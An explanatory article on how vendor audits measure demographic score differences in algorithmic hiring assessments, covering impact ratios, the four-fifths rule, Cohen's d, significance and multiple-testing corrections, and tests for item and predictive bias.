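# Auditing demographic score differences in hiring assessments: what vendor audits show and what they omit

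## What is a hiring assessment, and where can group differences enter?

A hiring assessment is a questionnaire, test or game that employers use to compare job applicants before deciding whom to interview or hire. Many employers buy the assessment from a vendor, a company that builds it, runs it online and scores the answers. The employer may get back a profile of each applicant's traits and abilities, a single number for how well the applicant fits the job, or a label such as "recommend". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, described such software in *Select Issues*, guidance it has since taken down. The guidance lists programs that give applicants "job fit" scores for personality, aptitude, cognitive skill or "cultural fit".

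Vendors also publish reports on whether their assessments treat demographic groups alike. An employer may think such a report covers the whole product when it covers only part of it. To tell which part, the employer has to know how an application moves through the system.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces applicant testing to the Chinese civil service examinations. Modern testing took hold in the early 1900s, when Western employers and universities grew more receptive to the idea that a test could reveal innate mental ability. The US government then tested soldiers in both world wars, and industry copied the practice afterwards. Cognitive tests have disadvantaged minority applicants for as long as employers have used them widely.

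The newer part of a hiring assessment is an algorithm that turns a candidate's answers into a prediction of how they would do in a job. Raghavan and colleagues went through a list of 322 recruitment companies in April 2019 and found 18 that clearly sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. Eleven used questions, six analysed video interviews and six used games; some vendors offered more than one type. Most had 50 or fewer employees.

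It is harder to say how many employers use such tools. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the think tank Brookings dating from about 2021, cites an industry survey in which 55% of US human resources leaders reported using predictive algorithms in hiring. That category includes CV-ranking software and many other tools besides assessments, so the figure is better read as a rough ceiling on the use of algorithmic assessments at that time than as an estimate of it. It is also too old to use as a 2026 figure.

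### One applicant, from invitation to decision

Suppose Ana sees an advertisement for a sales job at an insurance company, applies, and receives an email with a link to the assessment. The employer may send that link to every applicant or only to those whose CVs passed a first filter. Groups can already differ by this point. Brookings notes that the algorithms that distribute advertisements for science and engineering jobs can work against young women. A CV filter can also remove people before anyone has measured a trait. An auditor who works only from the assessment data cannot see the people who never received the link.

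Ana opens the link, rates how well some statements describe her ("I plan my week in advance"), and plays a short memory game. The vendor wrote the statements, designed the game and chose the time limit. The employer typically sets the deadline, chooses which languages to offer, and decides what to do when an applicant with a disability asks for an adjustment. A group difference could come from a statement that two groups read differently, or from a timed game that is harder on a cheap phone. In a recorded interview, it could come from the transcription, because speech recognition software has made more errors with African American speakers. Some applicants also give up halfway, and if one group does so more often than another, the average scores of those who finish will not show it.

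The vendor's software then converts Ana's answers into scores. Suppose she gets 70 out of 100 for planning and 40 for assertiveness. The vendor decides which answers earn points and which population to compare her with. This is the first stage at which anyone can measure a group difference, by subtracting one group's average score from another's. Psychologists usually express this score difference as Cohen's d, the gap divided by the typical spread of the scores. A gap may come from a faulty question or from a real difference among the people who happened to apply, and you can't tell which from its size alone.

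So far nothing has depended on the job. Now an algorithm combines Ana's trait scores into one fit score for insurance sales. The vendor builds the algorithm, but the employer often has a hand in it. Raghavan and colleagues sort the arrangements into three types:

- **Custom:** the vendor uses the employer's own data, for instance on its current staff.
- **Semi-custom:** the vendor tailors the assessment to the employer's needs without using its data.
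- **Pre-built:** the vendor supplies a ready-made assessment.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors gave enough detail on their websites to be classified. By a count of the published table, all fifteen offered a custom or semi-custom assessment, and only three also offered a pre-built one. Two employers who buy from the same vendor may therefore use quite different algorithms.

The choice and weighting of traits can create a group difference here, and so can the data used to build a custom algorithm. If the insurance company's managers have tended to give men better reviews for reasons unrelated to skill, an algorithm built to predict those reviews will give higher scores to applicants with whatever traits set those men apart, even though it never receives anyone's sex as an input.

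A fit score becomes a decision only when someone sets a cut-off, the score at which an applicant passes or moves up a tier, such as from "consider" to "recommend". The vendor may supply a default and the employer may change it, perhaps because 2,000 people applied and the recruiters have time for 200. Raising the cut-off reduces how many people pass, rarely by the same proportion in every group, even though applicants' answers stay the same.

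In the last stage, a recruiter who works for the employer sees Ana's label next to her CV. The recruiter may read every application and treat the label as a hint, or sort by score and stop after the first twenty names, and the vendor may never learn which. Recruiters also bring their own biases. Brookings cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. A recruiter can widen a gap that the software produced, but an employer can also make the outcome fairer by changing how it uses a biased ranking.

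An auditor controls none of these settings, but the auditor, or whoever hires the auditor, chooses where along this path to measure, which groups to compare, and which applicants to count.

### The questionnaire and the recommendation

Ana's application went through two parts of the assessment. The psychometric component consists of the questionnaires, tests or games and the trait and ability scores that the vendor computes from them. In the recommendation step, an algorithm combines those scores for a particular job and outputs a fit score, a rank or a tier.

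Ana's scores show why it helps to distinguish them. Suppose the sales algorithm gives assertiveness a weight of 0.8 and planning a weight of 0.2. Her fit score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46, which is below the cut-off of 60, so the software does not recommend her. Now suppose the same company is also hiring for its accounts department, and the algorithm for that job swaps the two weights. The same questionnaire answers then give Ana a fit score of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64, and the software recommends her.

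The same thing can happen to a group. If the women who apply score slightly higher than the men on planning and slightly lower on assertiveness, the vendor may call both gaps negligible. But the gaps can help women applying for the accounts job, where the algorithm gives more weight to planning, and hurt those applying for the sales job, where it gives more weight to assertiveness. The size of the effect depends on the weights and the cut-off. A report on the questionnaire may include neither, and its tables would be the same for both jobs.

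### Counting who passes

Average scores are one way to compare groups. The other is to count who gets through, and US regulators have mostly relied on counting.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women complete the assessment for the sales job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women pass. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass, so the rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, that is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8.

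Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a procedure that is neutral on its face. The four-fifths rule gives "substantially" a working meaning by treating an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If only 39 women had passed, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule would flag the procedure.

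The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other US federal bodies adopted as a common standard for judging tests and other ways of selecting workers. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". In December 2026, the agency rescinded its guidelines, as the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (WGAU, 2026).

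The ratio can be misleading in both directions, and the 1978 guidelines allow for that. If five of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is again 0.8. If one fewer woman passes, it drops to 0.6, which could easily be due to chance. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not amount to adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but chance would almost never produce a gap of 800 people. Such a difference can still be adverse impact under the guidelines if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

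The ratio also depends on who applies. It may look acceptable at an employer that has discouraged women from applying, because it counts only the few who applied anyway, and it may look poor at one whose energetic recruiting has attracted women quite unlike its usual female applicants. The guidelines allow for both cases. They cover only race, color, religion, sex and national origin, so an assessment can satisfy the four-fifths rule for every covered group while older or disabled applicants fail in large numbers.

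An impact ratio means little unless the reader knows what counted as passing. The Uniform Guidelines define the selection rate as the proportion of candidates "hired, promoted, or otherwise selected", and "otherwise selected" can apply to several of the stages Ana went through. The same hiring process can have a ratio of 0.9 for receiving the label "recommend" and 0.7 for getting an interview. The Guidelines define a selection procedure just as broadly, as any measure or combination of measures that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. This includes the questionnaire, the algorithm that combines its scores, and the recruiter's informal interview.

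Under the guidelines, an employer first checks whether the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact and, if it does, examines the components to find the source. If the total process shows no adverse impact, the enforcement agencies would usually leave the components alone. A vendor instead starts with one component, its own questionnaire, and may have no data on who was eventually hired.

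How an employer uses a score also matters under the guidelines. Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking applicants by it, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. An employer who switches from selecting anyone who scores above 60 to selecting the top twenty scorers has changed the procedure, even though the vendor's product is the same.

### Who writes the audits

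People use the word "audit" for very different kinds of documents. Brookings lists some of the choices left open, and it matters a great deal who makes them. An auditor may look at one algorithm or a random sample of many, analyse the raw data or accept statistics the vendor has already computed, and publish everything, a part, or nothing.

In a vendor's own technical report, the vendor's staff choose the product, the sample and the statistics, and decide what to print. These reports can contain a lot of useful data, and often nobody else has any. But vendors have talked more about bias than about evidence that their assessments work. In the table that Raghavan and colleagues compiled, 15 of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance somewhere on their websites. Only five mentioned validity, the evidence that a score is fit for its purpose, and two of those five claimed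 it without giving any support. The websites date from 2019, and the vendors may have had unpublished studies.

In a commissioned audit, the vendor pays an outside auditor. For example, the vendor HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA. According to Brookings, ORCAA examined the documentation for one HireVue assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders about possible improvements, but did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly test its models. Brookings also says that HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required anyone who wanted to read the audit document to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

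The main example of a legally required bias audit is the yearly audit of automated hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The rules prescribe a minimum set of calculations, so the vendor cannot choose only the flattering ones, but an auditor can stop at that minimum.

Independent researchers choose their own questions and have no obligations to the vendor, but they have less access to its models and data. Raghavan and colleagues could study only what vendors had published on their websites, because the models and the employee data used to build them were private. They therefore could not say whether any particular assessment was biased.

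Some work falls between these types. Researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments, with the company's cooperation and a grant paid before the results were known. They had access to the source code and representative data, and they kept the right to publish. They examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients. Brookings rates this audit far above the HireVue audit, but the researchers did not disclose specific bias statistics for the finished models.

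## How are score differences between groups measured?

Comparing average scores can give a very different impression of a tool than comparing pass rates. A gap in averages that psychologists would call small can produce a failing impact ratio when the employer takes only the top scorers. But someone who knows the average gap can estimate the ratio using one formula and two assumptions.

### Differences in average scores

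Suppose the men who apply for the insurance sales job average 62 points out of 100 for assertiveness, and the women average 58. Four points is a lot if nearly everyone scores between 55 and 65, and hardly noticeable if scores run from 10 to 100. Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, expresses the gap relative to that spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within each group:

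s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

The n's are the group sizes, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 20 points, s is 20, and a 4-point difference between the averages gives d = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The sign of d depends on which group's average is subtracted. In *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009) subtract the minority average from the majority average, so a positive d means the majority scored higher. Other reports may do the reverse.

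With a d of 0.2, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, the average man outscores about 58% of the women, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Because d has no units, you can compare a gap on a 100-point questionnaire with one on a game scored in milliseconds.

### Differences in pass rates

*Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis* (Morgan, 2010) uses the example of a company that selects 35 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for a customer service job. The impact ratio is 20% ÷ 35%, or 0.57. Auditors can summarise the same counts in at least two other ways.

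The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. A group's odds are the number who pass divided by the number who fail, which gives 35 ÷ 65 = 0.54 for men and 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 for women. The odds ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.54, or 0.46.

Cohen's h is a difference between two transformed rates, with the angles in radians:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gap of five percentage points gives a larger h there than near 50%. In Morgan's example, h is 0.34.

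These measures can rank the same two hiring processes in opposite orders. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares a very selective employer, which hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, with a lenient one, which hires 90% and 73%. The table adds the other measures to this example.

| Pass rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
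|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 20% | 15 points | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 90% and 73% | 17 points | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The selective employer fails the four-fifths rule and the lenient one passes, even though the lenient one has a much larger gap by every other measure in the table. This is because the impact ratio compares only pass rates, not rejection rates. The lenient employer rejects 10% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. Raghavan and Kim think it is far from obvious that the selective process is the greater threat to equal opportunity, but they don't conclude that the lenient one is always worse, since that depends on the job and the procedure.

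### Could the gap be due to chance?

Even if a procedure treats two groups identically, their pass rates will rarely match exactly. The usual check for large samples is the two-proportion z-test. An auditor first works out the overall pass rate p̄, which is everyone who passed divided by everyone who applied, and then calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. In Morgan's example, p̄ is 55 ÷ 200 = 0.275, the denominator is 0.063, and z is 0.15 ÷ 0.063, or about 2.38. If the company treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in fewer than 2% of samples. This percentage is the p-value, and by convention auditors call a result statistically significant if it is below 5%, which corresponds to a z beyond about 1.96. The OFCCP, the US Labor Department office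 that enforces anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors, used much the same threshold in its 2020 rules, which required a p-value below 0.05 or a gap of two standard deviations.

z depends on group sizes as well as pass rates, so the same pass rates can give very different values of z. Raghavan and Kim describe two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10 of each. The impact ratio is 0.67 at both. They rightly regard the gap at the larger firm as clearly more meaningful, but z is only 1.63 there and 0.52 at the smaller firm, so neither result is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would give a z of 5.2.

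In a large enough sample, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. If 50% of 20,000 men and 49% of 20,000 women pass, the gap is significant (z = 2.0), even though the impact ratio is 0.98. According to DCI Consulting's *OFCCP Releases FAQ Guidance on Practical Significance and Validation of Selection Procedures*, technology has made applicant pools so large that a significance test often adds no new information.

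An audit with a small sample can miss a large difference in pass rates. Suppose a tool would in the long run pass 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.7. An auditor with data on 50 men and 50 women has only about a one-in-three chance of getting a significant result. A report of "no significant differences" may therefore just mean that the sample was small. Common misuses of significance testing, according to Cascio and Aguinis (2001) in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, include treating such a result as evidence of equal rates and treating a smaller p-value as proof of a larger gap.

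The z-test is inaccurate for very small samples, so auditors use Fisher's exact test instead. According to Morgan, the OFCCP used it when there were fewer than 30 people in total and fewer than five in each subgroup. The test treats the number of men, the number of women and the number of people selected as fixed, and calculates how likely each possible split would be if selection ignored sex.

For example, ten men and ten women apply for five jobs, and four of the jobs go to men. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people out of 20. Of these, 2,100 contain exactly four men and 252 contain five, so random selection would produce a result at least this favourable to men with a probability of 2,352 ÷ 15,504, or 15%. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of women gives a p-value of 0.30. The impact ratio is very low, at 0.25, but the difference is far from statistically significant.

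Statisticians disagree about when Fisher's test is appropriate. It suits an employer who has decided in advance to hire exactly five people. When an assessment has a fixed cut-off, however, nobody knows beforehand how many applicants will score above 60. Morgan cites researchers who prefer other tests in that case, partly because Fisher's test tends to miss real gaps. One remedy, the mid-p correction, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It would lower the p-value in the example from 0.30 to 0.17.

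None of these tests can identify the cause of a gap. Cascio and Aguinis quote a 1987 appeals court decision, *Palmer v. Shultz*, which listed three possible causes: unlawful discrimination, a legitimate reason, or chance. A low p-value makes chance unlikely but doesn't show which of the other two is the cause.

### From an average gap to an impact ratio

If a vendor's report gives a d of 0.3 but no pass rates, an employer can estimate the impact ratio at any cut-off by assuming that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. De Corte and Lievens (2005) explain the reasoning in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*.

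Measure scores in standard deviations, and put the lower-scoring group's average at 0. The higher-scoring group's average is then at d. If the cut-off is at c, it is c above the first average and only c − d above the second. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, the pass rates are

lower-scoring group: 1 − Φ(c)

higher-scoring group: 1 − Φ(c − d)

and the impact ratio is the first divided by the second.

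If scores are normally distributed, d = 0.3, and 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above that group's average. It is 1.28 + 0.3 = 1.58 standard deviations above the other group's average, so only 5.7% of that group pass. The impact ratio is 5.7 ÷ 10, or 0.57.

If half of the higher-scoring group pass, the cut-off is at that group's average, which is 0.3 standard deviations above the other group's average. About 38% of the lower-scoring group then pass, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.76. If 90% of the higher-scoring group pass, 84% of the lower-scoring group pass, and the ratio is 0.93. Sackett and colleagues publish a large table of such conversions. The smaller table here comes from the formula and agrees with theirs apart from rounding.

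| d | 90% of higher-scoring group pass | 50% pass | 25% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The ratio falls from left to right in every row because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end. A small shift in the curve hardly changes how many people score above the middle, but it greatly changes how many score far out in the tail.

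The same tool can therefore pass the four-fifths rule at one cutoff and fail it at another. Suppose d is 0.2, and the software labels the top half of the men "consider" or better and the top tenth "recommend". The impact ratio for women is 0.84 for the first tier and 0.69 for the second. An auditor who checks only near the middle of the scores, as New York City's rules require for tools that output scores, would miss the low ratio in the top tier.

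The conversion from d to an impact ratio is accurate only if its assumptions hold. De Corte and Lievens consider them often adequate for tests of general ability in unscreened applicant groups, but they may not hold for the people left after a CV filter. Unequal spread matters a great deal at high cut-offs. Suppose two groups have the same average, so d is 0, but one group's scores are 10% more spread out. If 10% of that group pass a cut-off, only 7.9% of the other group do, and the impact ratio is 0.79. An auditor who has the individual scores should instead count the people above each cut-off that employers use.

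Even an exact count of who passes at one cut-off can hide a gap elsewhere in the ranking. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer could choose a cut-off at which the groups' pass rates match while the ranking above it favours one group. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, the matching pass rates don't help candidates who passed but rank near the bottom of the list.

### Why the label "small" says little about hiring

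Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these labels as rough conventions for behavioural science research, where a psychologist might want to know whether a difference is worth studying. They do not account for the cut-off score, on which the effect on hiring heavily depends.

The largest d that satisfies the four-fifths rule is about 0.70 when 90% of the higher-scoring group pass, 0.25 when 50% pass, and 0.12 when 10% pass. A "medium" gap of 0.5 can therefore satisfy the rule if an employer rejects only the lowest scorers, but when only the highest scorers get interviews, even a gap well below "small" can violate it.

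As the cut-off changes, the ratio of women's to men's pass rates can improve while the gap in the number who pass grows. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test on which men score higher on average, with a d of 0.2 (a fifth of a standard deviation). A cut-off that 100 men pass lets through 69 women, which is 31 fewer and a ratio of 0.69. A cut-off that 500 men pass lets through 421 women, which is 79 fewer but a ratio of 0.84. A vendor who describes a gap as negligible should say at which pass rate, and a table of ratios at several cut-offs would be more informative.

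### Small groups and combinations of groups

An auditor who compares men with women, and then white applicants with Black applicants, can miss a gap that affects only Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups take an assessment, and 50 white men, 48 white women, 48 Black men and 34 Black women pass. Overall, 49% of men and 41% of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.84. White and Black applicants also pass at 49% and 41%, respectively, so both comparisons satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 34 ÷ 50, or 0.68. Under the EEOC's guidance on hiring software, adverse impact on a group defined by both race and sex, such as Asian women, could be a violation in its own right.

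Splitting applicants by both sex and race produces some very small groups. New York City lets auditors leave out any category below 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), who work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, want the city to drop that exemption in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. In the census figures they use, women of two or more races make up 1.8% of New Yorkers, so an audit that matched the city's population could leave out a group of about 129,000 people.

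Auditors who use the exemption say such groups are too small for meaningful statistics, and sometimes they are right. If 8 of 20 people in a small group pass and 500 of 1,000 in the largest group do, the impact ratio is 0.8. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with these counts, runs from about 0.47 to 1.37. This sample is too small to show whether the tool passes the small group at half the rate of the large one or at a considerably higher rate than the large one.

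Precision depends on the number of people in a group, and a percentage is a poor measure of that. Two percent of a sample of 1,000 applicants is 20 people, while 2% of 200,000 is 4,000, which is plenty. An auditor could set the minimum as a head count, report raw counts with a confidence interval for smaller groups, and combine several years of data until there are enough people to analyse.

Small groups can also distort other groups' results, because the impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest pass rate. If a tool passes 50% of every group in the long run, a group of 20 still has about a 13% chance of having 13 or more members pass, a rate of at least 65%. Every group with a 50% pass rate would then have an impact ratio of 0.77 or less and appear to fail the four-fifths rule. The more small groups an auditor includes, the more likely it is that at least one will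 have an unusually high pass rate by chance.

### Testing many jobs at once

A vendor may supply algorithms for hundreds of jobs. If an auditor runs 100 tests on tools that have no real gaps, about five will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 tests would need a p-value below 0.0005. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real gaps.

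The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor flags. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a threshold of (k/m) × 0.05. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

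Suppose an auditor tests ten jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.016, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.13, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.88. The thresholds start at 0.005 and rise by 0.005 for each job. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025, and all the later ones are above theirs. The auditor therefore flags the first five jobs, including the third, even though its p-value is slightly above its own threshold of 0.015. The auditor would have flagged six jobs with no correction and only two with Bonferroni.

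Choosing which tests to include takes judgement, and the choice is easy to abuse. In this example, the second job had a p-value of 0.004, below its threshold of 0.010. If the auditor had run 190 more comparisons that showed nothing, the threshold for second place would have been 0.0005, and neither of the first two jobs would have been flagged. A vendor who wants a clean report could hide a bad result by adding comparisons unlikely to show a difference. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the set of tests in advance and publishing the uncorrected p-values as well.

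Correcting for multiple tests also does not help detect a small gap that recurs across many jobs. Suppose that for each of 20 jobs, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass. No method would flag any single job, where z is 1.1, but z is 5.1 for all 20 combined. The auditor can add up the counts here because they are the same for every job. When jobs differ in how many people pass and in who applies, the totals can mislead, and it is safer to calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps.

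### The dispute over the four-fifths rule

In 1978, the same year that the guidelines made the four-fifths rule standard, the legal scholar Elaine Shoben called it "an ill-conceived resolution" of the problem (quoted in Cascio and Aguinis). Shoben objected that the rule ignores sample size and the absolute difference between pass rates, and wanted a significance test instead. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early paper in *Management Science*, showed that the rule can often lead to large errors, both by flagging procedures that treat groups alike and by clearing ones that don't.

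De Corte and Lievens calculated how often this would happen in one realistic case. Sixty minority and 240 majority applicants take a test, and the top 30 scorers are selected. If the two groups' scores have exactly the same distribution, the minority group would get six of the 30 places on average. But 24% of the time it would get four or fewer, which puts the impact ratio below 0.8. If the true d is 0.5, the ratio is still 0.8 or above in more than one selection in ten.

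Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found similar rates of false alarms when they simulated two-stage hiring with no real difference between the groups. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority, the four-fifths rule gave a false alarm between 10% and 35% of the time when the employer was fairly selective. Testing each alarm for statistical significance removed many of the false ones, but in samples this small it would also remove many that reflect real gaps.

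The case for the four-fifths rule is mainly practical. The EEOC described it as "practical and easy-to-administer", a way to draw a first inference and prompt an employer to find out more. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, grant that it is intuitive and easy to calculate, but find many ambiguities in how people define and apply it. The committee that first suggested the rule worried that statistical tests would be too difficult for many of the officials who had to enforce the law. That reason is much weaker now that software can run Fisher's test instantly.

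Unlike a p-value, the impact ratio measures the size of a gap. An employer with 20,000 applicants of each sex would fail a significance test over a gap of one percentage point but would rightly pass the four-fifths rule. This is an argument for using both measures, and courts generally have, according to Raghavan and Kim. They find that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact. In 2020 the OFCCP combined its significance threshold with a graded scale for the impact ratio, rather than a single cutoff at 0.8. It considered a gap very unlikely to matter in practice if the ratio was above 0.9, unlikely between 0.8 and 0.9, likely between 0.7 and 0.8, and very likely below 0.7.

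The four-fifths rule is defensible as a first screen if the sample is large and someone follows up on what it flags, but it works much less well as a target. Three of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied in 2019 mentioned the rule on their websites. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model for gaps in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. Suppose a vendor does this until the ratio of women's to men's pass rates just reaches 0.8 at a cut-off that half of the men pass. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the standardized mean difference (d) is about 0.25. If an employer then raises the cut-off until only 10% of men pass, the ratio drops to about 0.62.

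## When is a score difference a sign of a biased test?

A difference in average scores doesn't by itself show that a test is biased. Tape measures, for example, accurately show that men are taller than women on average. Bias is harder to judge in hiring tests because nobody can observe assertiveness or reasoning ability directly, and the size of a score gap doesn't show what caused it.

The testing profession therefore doesn't treat a gap in average scores as proof of bias. Two documents set out its position in the US. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work, wrote the *Principles for the Validation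 and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the APA approved as an authoritative guideline.

In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper quote SIOP's definition of predictive bias as "systematic under- or overprediction of criterion performance" for a group. The criterion is whatever the test should predict, usually job performance. By this definition, a test is biased against women if women do better in the job than men with the same scores. A large gap in average scores is a reason to look for such bias, but a gap can exist without bias.

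One objection is that even an accurate test can carry past disadvantage into hiring. *A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing for Selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) reports that people from ethnic minorities and low-income backgrounds remain at a disadvantage in selection for many professional jobs. For example, an applicant whose school taught mathematics badly may get a low numeracy score that correctly reflects her skills. If an employer rejects her because of that score, she also misses out on a job because of her poor schooling. A psychologist can accept this objection and still call the test unbiased, because the objection is to how employers use the score. It is strongest when another selection method would predict performance equally well with a smaller score gap between groups.

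### Do the questions work the same way in each group?

Differential item functioning means that people of equal ability from different groups answer a question differently. Suppose a warehouse company gives a numeracy test to 300 applicants born in the US and 300 born abroad. One question is about delivery costs and another is about baseball batting averages. An auditor sorts the applicants by total score, then compares the groups among people with similar totals. In this example, 100 US-born and 200 foreign-born applicants have low totals, and the rest have high ones.

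| Share answering correctly | Low scorers, US-born / foreign-born | High scorers, US-born / foreign-born | Everyone, US-born / foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery question | 30% / 30% | 80% / 80% | 63% / 47% |
| Baseball question | 30% / 15% | 80% / 65% | 63% / 32% |

The delivery question has a gap of 16 to 17 points overall but none among people with similar totals, so it works the same way for both groups. The baseball question has a gap of 15 points at both levels of total score. Auditors often use the Mantel–Haenszel method to combine the levels into a single odds ratio, which is 1 for the delivery question and about 2.3 for the baseball question. The second ratio means that a US-born applicant's odds of answering correctly are more than twice those of a foreign-born applicant with a similar total. Someone then has to read the baseball question and decide whether the extra knowledge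 it requires is relevant to warehouse work.

This check works only if the total score is fair. If the whole test is in needlessly difficult English, every question may be harder for foreign-born applicants. The auditor would then match them with US-born applicants who are worse at arithmetic, and each question could look fair. The check also involves many comparisons, which produce false alarms, and it needs enough people from each group at each score level.

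Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Researchers usually check it with a statistical model of all the answers at once. In a simple version, each answer depends on the trait as follows:

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

τ is the question's starting level, and λ is how strongly the answer rises with the trait. The researcher first checks that the same questions belong together in both groups, for instance that the planning questions form one trait and the assertiveness questions another. The researcher then fits a model that forces λ to be equal across groups, followed by one that also forces τ to be equal. If a model fits the data clearly worse than the one before it, the added equality probably doesn't hold. Comparing average scores is safe only if both λ and τ are equal, or nearly so.

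Suppose the Spanish version of "I plan my week in advance" is worded slightly more strongly than the English one, so people are less willing to agree with it. λ is 0.8 in both languages, but τ is 2.0 in English and 1.7 in Spanish. If both groups have an average trait level of 2, the English speakers average 2.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and the Spanish speakers average 1.7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.3. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the groups differ by a d of 0.3 on this question even though their average trait levels are the same.

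The model can detect the faulty translation because the other questions don't show the same shift. But if one group describes itself more modestly on every question, and all the questions have the same λ, the result looks exactly like a lower average trait level. A questionnaire can also pass this check and still measure something irrelevant to the job. The check doesn't cover the algorithm that later combines several scales into one score.

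### Does the same score predict the same performance?

To find out whether a score means the same thing for the job, an auditor needs data on how people performed after they were hired. The usual check for differential prediction dates from a 1968 study of three colleges by Cleary. Aguinis and Culpepper write it as a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂M + β₃XM + e

Y is job performance, X is the test score, M is 1 for members of the group of interest and 0 for everyone else, and e is the prediction error. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, one line fits both groups and there is no predictive bias. If only β₂ differs from zero, the groups have parallel lines at different heights. If β₃ differs from zero, the lines have different slopes.

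Suppose managers rate salespeople from 1 to 5, and the data give these lines:

men: performance = 1.0 + 0.04 × score

women: performance = 1.4 + 0.04 × score

A man who scores 60 has a predicted rating of 3.4, and so does a woman who scores 50. A company with a cut-off of 60 for everyone would reject women who would do the job as well as some of the men it hires.

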